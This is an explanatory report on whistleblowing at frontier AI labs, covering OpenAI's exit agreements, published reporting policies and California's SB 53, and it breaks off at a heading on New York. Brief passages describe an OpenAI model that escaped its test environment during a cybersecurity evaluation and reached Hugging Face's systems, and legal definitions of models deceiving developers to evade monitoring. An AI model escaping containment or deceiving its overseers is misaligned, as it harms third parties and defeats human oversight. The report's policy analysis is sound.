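# Whistleblowers at Frontier AI Labs: What Follows a Disclosure, and How Disputed Deaths and Safety Claims Are Investigated

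## What is an AI lab whistleblower, and what can happen after one speaks?

A whistleblower is a current or former worker who reports wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it, inside or outside the organisation. An AI lab whistleblower works or worked at a frontier AI lab, a company that develops the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind or xAI. They may report an ordinary corporate offence like fraud, or a hazard specific to AI, such as a model that could help someone attack a power grid.

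An internal channel is a company's own route for raising such concerns, such as a hotline, a compliance office or a board committee. A report is a protected disclosure if its content and its recipient both meet a law's conditions, which makes it unlawful to punish the person for making it. An employee whose report is accurate can therefore still have no protection if she made it to the wrong person.

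Retaliation means harming a worker for making a report, for example through dismissal, demotion or threats. OSHA's *Know Your Rights*, a guide from the US Labor Department's workplace safety agency, includes any action that would dissuade a reasonable employee from raising a concern, such as blacklisting, false accusations of poor performance or leaving someone out of important meetings. In the guide's example, a worker tells her employer that she has called the agency about a fire hazard. A few days later, the employer refuses to let her swap shifts but still lets everyone else do so.

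People disagree about how broadly to define "whistleblower". Ethical Systems' *Internal Reporting* prefers the term "internal reporting" for a complaint to someone inside the organisation, and uses "external whistleblowing" for going to the press or a government agency. A stricter definition by the scholar Jubb, quoted in *Whistleblowing and the machine* (2026), requires the disclosure to get onto the public record and reach an outside body that could put things right. Under that definition, a researcher who warns only her own board is not a whistleblower. This seems too narrow for AI labs, because her employer can still punish her for the warning, and some laws protect such warnings.

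### Four acts under one name

Journalists tend to call an employee a whistleblower if she does any of four different things: reports a concern inside the company, takes it to an authority such as a state attorney general, gives a reporter documents or an interview, or resigns and publishes a warning.

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), its general law on whistleblowers, makes similar distinctions between internal reporting, external reporting (only to a competent authority) and public disclosure. A resignation letter has no category of its own. It is a public disclosure if it contains information about a breach of the laws that the directive covers, but a letter that says only that the company is heading somewhere terrible is a former employee's opinion, though it may be well worth hearing.

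People apply the label "whistleblower" loosely, as two cases show. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) uses it for three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026. *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (Huo, 2026) reports that the company says they mishandled sensitive information, while they say it punished them for being outspoken about safety. According to *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), an opinion piece by whistleblower advocates, the three also deny having dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required, so by their own account they leaked nothing.

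Suchir Balaji, a former OpenAI researcher, told the *New York Times* in October 2024 that the company was breaking copyright law. *An OpenAI whistleblower was found dead in his apartment* (Garfinkle and Schwartz, 2025), published in *Fortune*, reported that some people object to calling him a whistleblower because he revealed no previously unknown inside information. He still fits the broad definition, since he was a former worker alleging wrongdoing. He offered an insider's interpretation of the law, which lawyers who spoke to *Fortune* thought was weak.

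Whistleblowers often report a concern inside their organisation first and then take it outside. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examined 30 whistleblowers from 15 industries, in cases dating from 1978 to 2020. Half first told someone inside the organisation and half went straight outside, but at least 83% made their final report to an outsider. Between 57% and 67% suffered retaliation, and between 43% and 57% suffered harm to their careers; the ranges allow for cases with missing information. The sample came from lists of notable whistleblowers, so it excluded complaints that managers quickly and quietly resolved. Earlier research that did not rely on famous cases also found a shift from internal to external reporting, but the retaliation figure is a less reliable guide to what happens after an ordinary complaint.

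### Why AI is an awkward case

Whistleblower law mostly developed to cover reports of lawbreaking, but much of what worries people inside AI labs is legal. Thirteen current and former lab employees made this complaint in a 2024 open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) points out that federal law protects disclosures of a "substantial and specific danger" only when a government employee makes them. Private companies build most frontier models, and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) found that protections are generally weaker for private-sector staff.

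In *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, Bullock and Arnold (2025) describe a hypothetical case. A lab finds in a routine evaluation that its new model, with a little coaxing, can plan and carry out devastating cyberattacks. Under pressure from rivals, the lab adds safeguards that its staff think anyone could bypass, releases the model and publicly misstates the test results. An employee confidentially reports this to a government agency, and the lab fires her. Bullock and Arnold doubted in June 2025 that she would have legal recourse, because it was so unclear whether the lab had broken a law.

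The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, narrowed that gap three months later. It protects certain employees who report a violation of the statute or a specific and substantial danger arising from a "catastrophic risk". The risk must be of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in property damage. The cyberattacks in Bullock and Arnold's hypothetical would do tens of millions of dollars of damage, far below the monetary threshold, so their employee would do better to report the false statements.

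Confidentiality also makes it hard for an employee to prove her claims. The proof that a model is dangerous, or that a lab ignored a warning, is usually in test logs and internal messages that the company treats as secret. To convince outsiders, she needs to show them material she has promised not to share. The company sometimes has good reason for secrecy, and Bullock and Arnold accept that too broad a law would let a disgruntled employee give valuable technical secrets to a competitor.

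Often only the people who helped build a model know enough to identify its risks, and many of them own equity in the company. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) lists a rising company valuation among the factors that could lead staff to withhold information, even from reviewers the company has let in. The sums can be large. Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI researcher, put nearly $2 million of equity at risk in 2024 by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, which later backed down.

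Some of these people also have power that a whistleblower at a bank or a factory rarely has, because their skills are scarce. Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, describes pay packages in the hundreds of millions of dollars for the most elite researchers, and executives who have to take their objections seriously. Only a few researchers have that much leverage, and a junior tester with far less is bound by the same confidentiality agreement.

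### One skipped test, four routes

Suppose a large lab has promised in its published safety framework to test every new model for cyberattack skills before release. When a rival launches early, the lab brings its own release forward, and an engineer on the safety team notices that nobody ran the test.

The lab may well have broken California law. SB 53 requires a large developer (one with annual revenue above $500 million) to follow its own published framework, with a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The developer must also publish a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments when it releases a new frontier model. If that summary claims a test that never took place, the false statement can also be a violation, unless the company made it reasonably and in good faith.

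Whether skipping the test violated the lab's framework depends on the framework's wording. If the lab promised to test only "where appropriate", there may be no violation, and the engineer has to base her disclosure on the danger itself. She then needs reasonable cause to believe that the model could contribute to a catastrophe, without the results of the test that would have shown whether it could.

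Inside the company, the statute protects a whistleblower who reports to her manager or to a colleague on the risk team with authority to investigate. It does not protect a conversation with a friend in another department. She can also use the anonymous process that large developers must offer to "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The company must then update her monthly on its investigation and share the disclosures with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, except any officer or director she has accused.

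The company is best placed to check the engineer's claim about the missing test, because it has the logs and could run the test itself. But it also has a reason to find that nothing went wrong. Even if the engineer reports anonymously, her manager can probably guess who she is if only five people knew about the missing test. She may then stop being invited to the meetings where people decide about releases, even if she isn't fired.

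**To an authority.** The whistleblower can write to California's Attorney General or to a federal authority, and her employer may not use a contract to stop her. The state exempts her report from public-records requests. The Attorney General may share it with the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies. Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty. An investigator could compare the lab's framework with its release summary right away, since both are public. Establishing whether the test took place is harder and requires company records or a witness.

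On paper, reporting to the Attorney General is a whistleblower's safest way to take a concern outside the company, but she may hear nothing back. SB 53 sets no deadline for the Attorney General to respond to her, whereas the European Union requires its authorities to give feedback within three months, or six in justified cases.

SB 53 does not include the press on its list of recipients for disclosures, and Bullock and Arnold note that the federal bill they favour, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would not cover disclosures to the media either. The European directive does protect a person who goes public, but only if an authority has failed to act in time, or if the person reasonably believes that the danger is imminent or that reporting to an authority would bring retaliation or achieve little.

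A reporter can ask for documents, look for a second source and put the allegation to the company. Once the model is on sale, outside experts can also probe it for cyberattack capabilities. Their results would help show whether the model is dangerous, but not whether the lab skipped its test. The engineer may have breached her confidentiality agreement and given the company a lawful-sounding reason to fire or sue her. Daren Firestone, an attorney who works with whistleblowers, told *Fortune* that he advises clients to stay anonymous and use official channels such as government tip lines, partly because speaking out can be isolating.

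Some employees raise concerns by resigning in public, where nobody in particular has a duty to reply. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reported that safety researchers left both OpenAI and Anthropic this way in February 2026. In September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying that AI labs were gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science (research on making AI systems behave as intended), replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026).

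Such agreement from a senior colleague supports a judgement about risk, but it would help the engineer less because her claim is about one event on one date. If she writes only that the lab "cuts corners", she probably stays within her contract, but nobody can check that claim. If she names the test, people can press the company for an answer, but she exposes herself to a lawsuit. She has also given up her salary, any unvested equity, and access to the systems that would show whether the lab later ran the test.

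### Three questions to keep apart

Suppose the lab fires the engineer two months after her report. The firing would not prove that she was right, nor would a mistake in her report prove that the firing was fair.

The engineer's claim is true only if nobody ran the test. A contractor may have run it without her knowledge, in which case she was wrong.

When OSHA investigates retaliation, it looks for four things: the employee engaged in protected activity, the employer knew or suspected it, the employer took an adverse action, and the activity motivated or contributed to that action. The employee's report doesn't have to be true. SB 53 requires reasonable cause to believe it, and the European directive requires reasonable grounds at the time of reporting, so an employee who makes an honest and sensible mistake is still protected. A true report doesn't prove retaliation either, because a lab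 may have skipped a test, as an employee reported, and still have fired her for something unrelated.

In a few cases, a third question is how the person died. A medical examiner, the official (usually a physician) who determines the cause and manner of a sudden or violent death, must answer it from physical evidence and the circumstances. San Francisco authorities ruled Balaji's November 2024 death a suicide, and his parents believe it was a homicide. Determining whether OpenAI infringed copyright would not establish how he died.

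## What do company contracts and internal channels let employees say?

Two kinds of contract can restrict what an AI lab's employees say. A non-disclosure agreement, which is common across Silicon Valley, forbids them to share confidential information, such as test logs or model designs. A non-disparagement agreement forbids them to criticise the company, even with facts that are already public. An engineer who has signed only a non-disclosure agreement can still say that she left because she distrusts the company's leaders, but a non-disparagement agreement would forbid this.

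### The OpenAI exit agreements

In May 2024, the Vox news report *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* (Piper, 2024) revealed that OpenAI's exit agreement barred former employees from criticising the company for life. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and later broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity, probably worth millions of dollars.

Equity is a stake in the company that employees receive as part of their pay, and it vests (becomes theirs) in stages as they keep working. Business Insider noted that it often makes up most of a technology worker's pay, because people accept a lower salary in the hope that the company will succeed. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

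OpenAI made the threat in its separation letter. Departing employees with vested "units", its form of equity, were "required to sign a release of claims agreement within 60 days" to keep them, according to the text Vox published. Signing a release of claims means giving up the right to sue. Companies often offer people who leave something extra for their silence, such as a few months' salary, but OpenAI offered its departing employees only what they had already earned. The founding documents of the holding company that managed the equity also gave OpenAI almost unlimited power to take units back from former employees or stop them from selling, so even those who kept their units could worry that they would never be able to cash them in.

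The agreement also forbade signatories to admit that it existed. When a former safety researcher didn't criticize OpenAI, outsiders couldn't tell whether she had no complaints or was barred from voicing them. Researchers who had signed also couldn't warn colleagues still at the company about what they would have to sign when they left. A reporter who wanted to write about the agreement needed a source who was willing to break it or had never signed it.

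Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign the agreement. He left OpenAI because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly around the time of AGI, meaning AI that can do most work at least as well as people. He said publicly that he had given up his equity, which was worth nearly $2 million by one account. OpenAI soon promised not to cancel anyone's vested equity, so refusing may have cost him nothing, though he had no way of knowing that at the time.

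A day after the first story, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded in a statement that *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* reproduces. He said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, but acknowledged that the exit papers had contained a provision for cancelling it. He said he had not known about the provision and should have, and that this was one of the few times he had been truly embarrassed running the company.

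Vox then obtained more documents from former employees, hundreds of them according to Gizmodo, and compared the signatures with what the executives had said. Altman's signature was on incorporation papers dated April 10, 2023, which contained the powers over equity. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, had told staff in a message leaked to Vox that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it only about a month earlier. But Kwon and the head of human resources had both signed the separation letter that set the 60-day deadline. Vox published documents with its story.

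The signatures prove that these executives approved the papers, but not that anyone read every clause, since executives sign many standard forms. The defence that they missed the condition is more plausible for dense incorporation papers than for a letter that states it in one plain sentence. Some former staff rejected that defence altogether. In April 2025, twelve of them asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI (Fortune, 2025). One of the twelve, Todor Markov, accused Altman in a court declaration of lying to employees about how much he knew.

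OpenAI withdrew the terms within days of the second story. It told Vox that it was contacting former employees who had signed the standard exit agreement, that it would not cancel their vested equity, and that it released them from the ban on criticism. The release did not cover mutual agreements, in which the company and the employee promise not to criticise each other. Some observers doubted that every former employee had received the message, because anyone still under contract could not say so. The Vox reporter later wrote that she was quite confident the company had withdrawn the agreement widely.

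People released from a ban on criticism were still bound by confidentiality. In July 2024, whistleblowers complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI's agreements could penalise staff who went to regulators, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers*. OpenAI denied that it had ever tried to bar such reports. Anthropic publicly gave up non-disparagement clauses in its severance agreements the same month.

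### The Right to Warn letter

*A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* appeared on June 4, 2024, less than two weeks after the second Vox story. Thirteen current and former lab employees signed the letter. Eleven were from OpenAI, including Kokotajlo, and two were from Google DeepMind, one of whom had earlier worked at Anthropic. Six signatories withheld their names, including all four who were still at OpenAI.

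They asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

1. The company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by interfering with vested equity.
2. It will offer a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns about risk with its board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organisation.
3. It will support open criticism, and let current and former staff raise such concerns in public as long as they protect trade secrets.
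4. It will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

Publishing confidential information can do harm beyond giving secrets to a competitor. An employee who releases a test log to prove that a model can plan a cyberattack may give a criminal the plan. She can also hurt the safety team, because researchers need to be able to share tentative concerns without seeing them in a newspaper. If any colleague can decide alone that the internal process has failed, researchers may write less down, and managers may show worrying results to fewer people.

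The signatories accepted part of this objection. They agreed that people who report risks should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily, and they claimed the right to publish it only where no adequate process exists. They did not settle who decides whether a process is adequate, and employees and employers will often disagree. The objection is much weaker against the first principle, because forbidding a former employee to say she thinks the company is reckless doesn't protect any trade secret.

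### Five companies' channels in 2026

A lab that wants staff to raise concerns internally needs a channel they trust. OpenAI published its three-page whistleblowing policy in October 2024, a few months after the dispute over its exit agreements. In July 2025 Whistleblower-Netzwerk (2025), a German charity that supports whistleblowers, announced Publish Your Policies, a campaign asking the other frontier labs to do the same. More than 35 signatories joined, including former lab employees, lawyers and academics. Anthropic published a policy in December 2025, and OpenAI replaced its own with a 13-page version in January 2026.

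The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not published their whistleblowing policies by June 2026, when its evidence collection ended. The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Outsiders know about these three policies mostly from codes of conduct and the companies' answers to the institute's surveys, so the last three columns of the table below are less certain than the first two.

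| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Yes | For its safety framework only | No, but Google's code of conduct is public | No, but its code of conduct has a summary | No |
| Who may report | Employees, interns, contractors and other service providers; former staff only in the EU | Employees and board members, apparently also research partners | Employees and the extended workforce | All Meta personnel | Employees |
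| What counts | Misconduct and AI safety concerns | Breaches of the safety framework | Breaches of the code and of AI safety commitments | Breaches of the code; a protocol for AI risks is in preparation | Details not public |
| Anonymity | Yes, with two-way messages | Yes, with two-way messages | No evidence of two-way messages | Hotline, but no evidence of two-way messages | No evidence of two-way messages |
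| Who handles reports | Compliance, with other teams or experts | Responsible Scaling Officer | Details not public | Compliance and legal staff | Details not public |
| Deadlines | 2 business days and 30 days, for misconduct | None found | Almost none | None found | None found |
| Appeal | None | None found | Some provision | None found | None found |
| Outside reporting | Any authority; the media only in limited cases in the EU | Authorities | Authorities and, in some cases, the media | Authorities | Government agencies, about imminent threats to public safety |

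OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) divides reports into two kinds and handles them differently. One kind concerns misconduct, which means breaking the law or company policy. OpenAI aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days. It then checks for conflicts of interest and assigns the report to an investigator, who collects documents and interviews the people involved. OpenAI updates the reporter within 30 days, unless there are extenuating circumstances.

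An "AI safety concern" is a good-faith worry that a model or product could cause harm. OpenAI's compliance team reviews the concern with experts on the subject, though OpenAI states that this is not a formal investigation. The team checks whether the right people are making the decision, or have made it, with enough information. If it concludes that they have, it may take no further action. Otherwise it can take the concern to senior leaders, the company's Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI sets no deadline for the review or for these later steps. It promises people who report anonymously only that compliance will tell them when the review has ended.

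Suppose OpenAI employs the engineer who noticed that nobody had run a cyberattack test before a release. The company lists failing to comply with the Preparedness Framework, its published safety framework, as an AI safety concern, and intentionally violating a safety policy as misconduct. If her managers skipped the test deliberately, she should get an investigator and an update within 30 days. If they forgot, or argue that the framework didn't require the test, she gets a review with no deadline. She probably can't know which happened until somebody investigates.

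OpenAI's policy leaves former employees out of its general definition of who is covered and includes them only in an appendix for the European Union. This is a strange gap, since the company's treatment of departing employees started the argument. The policy classes leaks to the media as misconduct. It lets staff go to any government authority without telling OpenAI first, and names the California Attorney General's hotline. The EU appendix also describes the limited cases in which EU law protects people who go public.

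Anthropic's public policy is narrower. It covers only breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's safety framework, and leaves other violations of law or company rules to a policy that Anthropic has not published. *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), the nonprofit project that runs the publication campaign, describes where a report goes. An employee can file it anonymously through NAVEX, a reporting tool. It goes to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who in December 2025 was Jared Kaplan, or to the company's president if the report is about that officer. Both are executives, so an employee who thinks the whole leadership is ignoring the framework would be reporting to one of the people they are accusing. Anthropic revised the policy in February 2026 to add more channels and a way to ask informally whether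 something might be a breach.

Meta told the Future of Life Institute that it was developing a similar procedure for its own safety framework. Reports would ultimately go to an internal governance team, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk. When the institute asked xAI in 2025 why its policy was private, xAI answered that the policy applied only to its employees (Future of Life Institute, 2025). That doesn't explain much, because the policies that OpenAI and Anthropic have published also largely apply only to their own employees.

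The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* concludes that all of a large developer's employees, not only its safety staff, can most likely report violations of the law through the anonymous channel that SB 53 requires.

### How outside assessors rate them

The Future of Life Institute scored each company's whistleblowing policy from 0 to 10 on 29 criteria, drawn mainly from an international standard, business guidelines and the EU's whistleblower directive. Anthropic averaged 5.7, Google DeepMind 5.6, OpenAI 5.4, Meta 4.7 and xAI 1.0. The institute gave a zero wherever it found no information, so xAI's score reflects missing information as well as any weakness in its policy.

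The gaps between the top three are too small to be meaningful. OpenAI scored 0 for anonymous two-way reporting, although its policy describes a hotline that lets staff exchange messages with the compliance team anonymously. Changing that score to 10 would raise OpenAI's average to about 5.6. But OpenAI also got full marks for its deadlines, although it has set them only for misconduct, and a stricter marker would lower that score.

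Google DeepMind scored higher than OpenAI without publishing a whistleblowing policy. The institute credited what Google had reported in the survey, and outsiders can't check whether those answers overstate the policy's protections. They can check OpenAI's answers against its published policy. The survey asked whether each company's policy protects people who take a concern to outsiders such as regulators, journalists or civil society groups. OpenAI chose the answer for full protection, then added a note that its policy specifically protects reports to government agencies. OpenAI's general rules promise no protection to an employee who talks to a journalist.

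None of the five companies showed that it measures how well its whistleblowing system works, and none monitors for retaliation for a full year after an investigation ends. Google DeepMind got half marks for a right of appeal, and the other four scored nothing. Meta scored 0 on whether it states that its non-disclosure and non-disparagement agreements cannot block reports about safety, while Anthropic and Google DeepMind each scored 9 and OpenAI scored 7.

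AIWI reviewed the 2024 version of OpenAI's raising concerns policy with a group of lawyers and scholars and sent the company 13 recommendations. OpenAI replied that it was already working on a revision. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) found that the new version at least partly met eight of the 13, including three of the five AIWI considered critical, and called it the most comprehensive policy at any frontier lab. AIWI credited OpenAI with adding a separate category for AI safety concerns, giving compliance staff a larger role in place of the legal department, and setting new deadlines.

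It also found serious gaps in OpenAI's policy, which doesn't explain how independent the compliance team is from executives or what an employee can do if she disagrees with the outcome. The policy also doesn't mention the monthly updates that SB 53 requires. The law applies anyway, but an employee who reads only the policy won't know to expect the updates.

### What a written policy can't show

AIWI itself warns that policies are statements, not action. Altman said OpenAI had never used the power in its exit agreements to cancel equity, and nobody has shown otherwise, but the threat still gave employees a strong reason to keep quiet. Similarly, a promise of protection can fail if employees don't believe it, even if the company would keep it.

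They have some reason for doubt. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* pointed out that most OpenAI staff work "at will", which means the company can dismiss them without giving a reason. AIWI adds that a company's internal policy usually gives employees no legally enforceable rights unless the company explicitly says it does and does not withdraw those rights in the employment contract. An employee whom OpenAI punished for a report would probably have to rely on a statute, because the policy's ban on retaliation might not be enforceable in court.

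Meta's conduct also seems at odds with its reasonable score. Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of global public policy at Facebook, wrote a critical memoir called *Careless People*. Meta argued that the book broke a non-disparagement agreement she had signed on leaving, and obtained an emergency arbitration ruling that forbids her to promote the book or disparage the company. She faces a fine of $50,000 for each breach. The institute's expert reviewers cited the case in judging that Meta's record did not match its policy. They said the same of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, partly because of disputed dismissals. Those are allegations, and a British tribunal has already rejected one of the claims against Google that the institute listed.

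The available statistics on the risk of internal reporting are hard to use. AIWI cites figures from the Securities and Exchange Commission showing that about 75% of people in successful cases had first reported internally, as had 95% of those in the retaliation cases it documented. Neither figure gives the chance that an employee who uses her company's hotline will suffer for it. An employer can retaliate only against someone whose report it knows about or suspects, so people who reported internally would make up most of the retaliation cases under almost any system.

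Frontier labs could supply better evidence by publishing annual statistics on their whistleblowing systems, as Microsoft, Volkswagen and Siemens do, but none regularly publishes such figures. The Future of Life Institute suggests an anonymous staff survey in which at least 70% agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear. Anthropic has publicly committed to monitoring and reviewing its system, and was the first frontier lab to do so, according to AIWI. It has also shared some information about how much staff use the system with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

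A count of reports would need to be read alongside how many people chose to stay anonymous, how often a report changed a decision, and what later happened to the people who reported. On its own, a low count could mean that a lab has few problems or that nobody trusts the hotline. OpenAI says that it may contact people 30 to 45 days after closing certain kinds of case to ask whether anyone has punished them. Its examples include harassment and retaliation, but not AI safety concerns. Its definition of retaliation also excludes "honest feedback or performance management", so a manager could punish an employee in the employee's next annual review and describe it as feedback.

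## Which laws protect an employee who reports an AI safety risk?

Most American employees work at will, so an employee who warns about an AI model needs a statute that covers her job, what she reported and whom she told. No American statute covers all three for everyone at a frontier lab, and the most specific one, California's SB 53, excludes most of a lab's staff. European and British laws cover more people and sometimes protect disclosures to journalists.

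### SB 53

The whistleblower chapter of SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Counsel Stack's *California § 1107* (2025). It protects only covered employees, whose job is to deal with the risk of critical safety incidents. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the enacted text, these incidents include a model injuring someone after escaping its developer's control, and a theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) that leads to injury or property damage. They also include a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raises the risk of a catastrophe.

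The chapter clearly covers a researcher who runs cyberattack tests, but it probably doesn't cover a data engineer who comes across a suppressed test result, however good her evidence. An earlier draft of the bill protected any employee, according to a California Legislature analysis. The San Francisco Public Press found in the state's archive of letters that opponents objected strongly to the early whistleblower provisions and that legislators edited them heavily. The bill's sponsor, state senator Scott Wiener, said he couldn't recall the details of its late amendments.

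A covered employee can report a violation of SB 53's safety rules or a danger that meets its catastrophic threshold (more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage). A fall in the value of shares doesn't count towards the billion. The model must also cause the harm in one of these ways:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
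- carrying out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

A chatbot that gave a million people bad medical advice, one at a time, would fall outside this definition.

SB 53 protects disclosures to the Attorney General, federal authorities, the employee's managers, and covered colleagues with authority to investigate or correct the problem. The list omits California's Office of Emergency Services, even though SB 53 makes that office responsible for collecting reports of critical safety incidents. The law therefore doesn't protect an employee who warns only that office about a danger that breaks no law.

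Every frontier developer must obey the ban on retaliation, but only large ones have to run the anonymous internal channel. An employee may use that channel if she believes in good faith that there is a danger or a violation, but she is protected from retaliation only if she has reasonable cause for her belief. Someone who sincerely reports a rumour may therefore use the channel, but could lose in court if her manager identifies her and fires her.

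In court, the employee first has to show that retaliation more likely than not contributed to her punishment, even if it wasn't the main reason. The company then has to prove by clear and convincing evidence, a much higher standard, that it would have done the same for legitimate, independent reasons even if she had reported nothing. Suppose the lab fires the engineer who reported the skipped cyberattack test and blames missed deadlines. An email in which her manager calls the report disloyal might well be enough to meet the first requirement. The lab would then need strong evidence, such as written warnings from before she reported.

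If the employee wins, the court can make the company pay her legal fees. She can also ask for an injunction during the case, such as an order to keep her in her job. Under section 1107.1, as reproduced by FindLaw, the judge must grant appropriate relief if there is reasonable cause to believe the company broke the law, and must consider whether punishing her would deter her colleagues from reporting. An appeal doesn't suspend the order. Such an order could matter more than damages to someone whose evidence is on company servers. But the chapter offers no reward for reporting and sets no fine for retaliation, since the state's civil penalty applies only to breaches of the safety rules.

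### What the 10^26 threshold means now

Under SB 53, a company becomes a frontier developer when it trains, or starts to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company had released that year used less, including some that advanced the frontier. SB 53 counts the later stages of training, and backslashN (2026) noted in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that Anthropic had confirmed its figure includes them too.

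Anthropic's safety staff don't lose their protection because of this. A company needs only one model above the threshold to be a frontier developer, and "most" suggests Anthropic has trained at least one. A commenter on the LessWrong post thought its largest models, Mythos and Fable, might be above the threshold.

The computing threshold also matters less for reports of danger than for reports of violations. The whistleblower chapter defines a catastrophic risk as one from a frontier developer's "foundation model", which has no computing minimum. A covered employee at Anthropic can therefore report a catastrophic danger from a model trained with 10^25 operations. But the duties to publish test summaries and follow a safety framework apply only to "frontier models", which are trained with more than 10^26 operations.

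If the untested model in the engineer's case was below SB 53's threshold, skipping its test probably didn't violate the law. She might still be able to argue that she is protected, because the law requires only that she had reasonable cause to believe there was a violation. Labs usually keep their training figures secret, even from many of their staff, so she could reasonably have assumed that her company's newest model was above the threshold.

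SB 53's whistleblower chapter does not protect people at a lab that has never crossed the law's threshold of 10^26 training operations. A small company with very efficient methods could train a dangerous model with 9 × 10^25 operations, and its safety staff would have to rely on other laws. Outsiders would struggle to tell which companies are below the threshold. Our World in Data reports an estimate of about 9.4 × 10^26 operations for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, but about half of the notable models in its database have no figure.

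Since June 2026, Anthropic has proposed lowering the threshold to 10^25, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site IT之家. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that relying on 10^26 alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside the rules. In that incident, an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Wiener also considers it a mistake that the law didn't cover the incident, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 the month after the break-in, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

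A lower threshold might not have been enough, because SB 53's safety rules count a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A break-in that hurts nobody can therefore go unreported whatever the model's size. The state's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the law's definitions of frontier models and developers by January 1, 2027. It has to consider whether outsiders could verify which models the law covers, which is hard when the limit is based on secret numbers.

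### Section 1102.5 and securities law

California Labor Code section 1102.5 protects employees in every industry. It covers a data engineer or an accountant at an AI lab who reports a suspected violation of local, state or federal law to any government or law enforcement agency, her manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate. SB 53 expressly preserves this right for people who are not "covered employees" under that law. Section 1102.5 would probably protect the data engineer if she reported that the lab lied in its published risk summary, but not if she reported only that the new model could help someone black out a city, because the lab may not have broken any law.

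Section 1102.5 can protect employees who do qualify better than SB 53. The burden of proof is the same under both laws, but CalCPA's *Don't Labor Under New Laws* (2024) describes an amendment that creates a presumption of retaliation if an employer punishes someone within 90 days of certain protected acts. The employer can rebut the presumption with a legitimate reason. SB 53 has no equivalent, so the engineer fired two months after her report has reason to sue under both laws if she can.

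Federal securities law protects employees who report that their company is deceiving investors. For example, a lab might tell investors that every model has passed its cyberattack tests when nobody has tested the latest one. If the claim would matter to a reasonable investor, it may be fraud, even if the lab is privately held.

The Securities and Exchange Commission's (SEC) Rule 21F-17, adopted in 2011, forbids impeding anyone from contacting SEC staff about a possible securities violation, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. In 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company, $225,000 because its separation agreements made departing employees give up whistleblower awards. The SEC didn't need to show that the agreements had silenced anyone. The July 2024 complaint about OpenAI's contracts made a similar argument.

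An employee's protection from retaliation depends partly on whom she tells. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 gives double back pay to someone whose employer punishes her for reporting to the SEC, and the agency pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million. But in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the act's ban on retaliation doesn't protect someone who has reported only inside the company. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act does protect internal reports, mainly at publicly traded companies such as Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, but the employee must complain to the Labor Department within 180 days. At a privately held lab in California, someone who tells only her manager about investor fraud must rely on section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code.

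### New York

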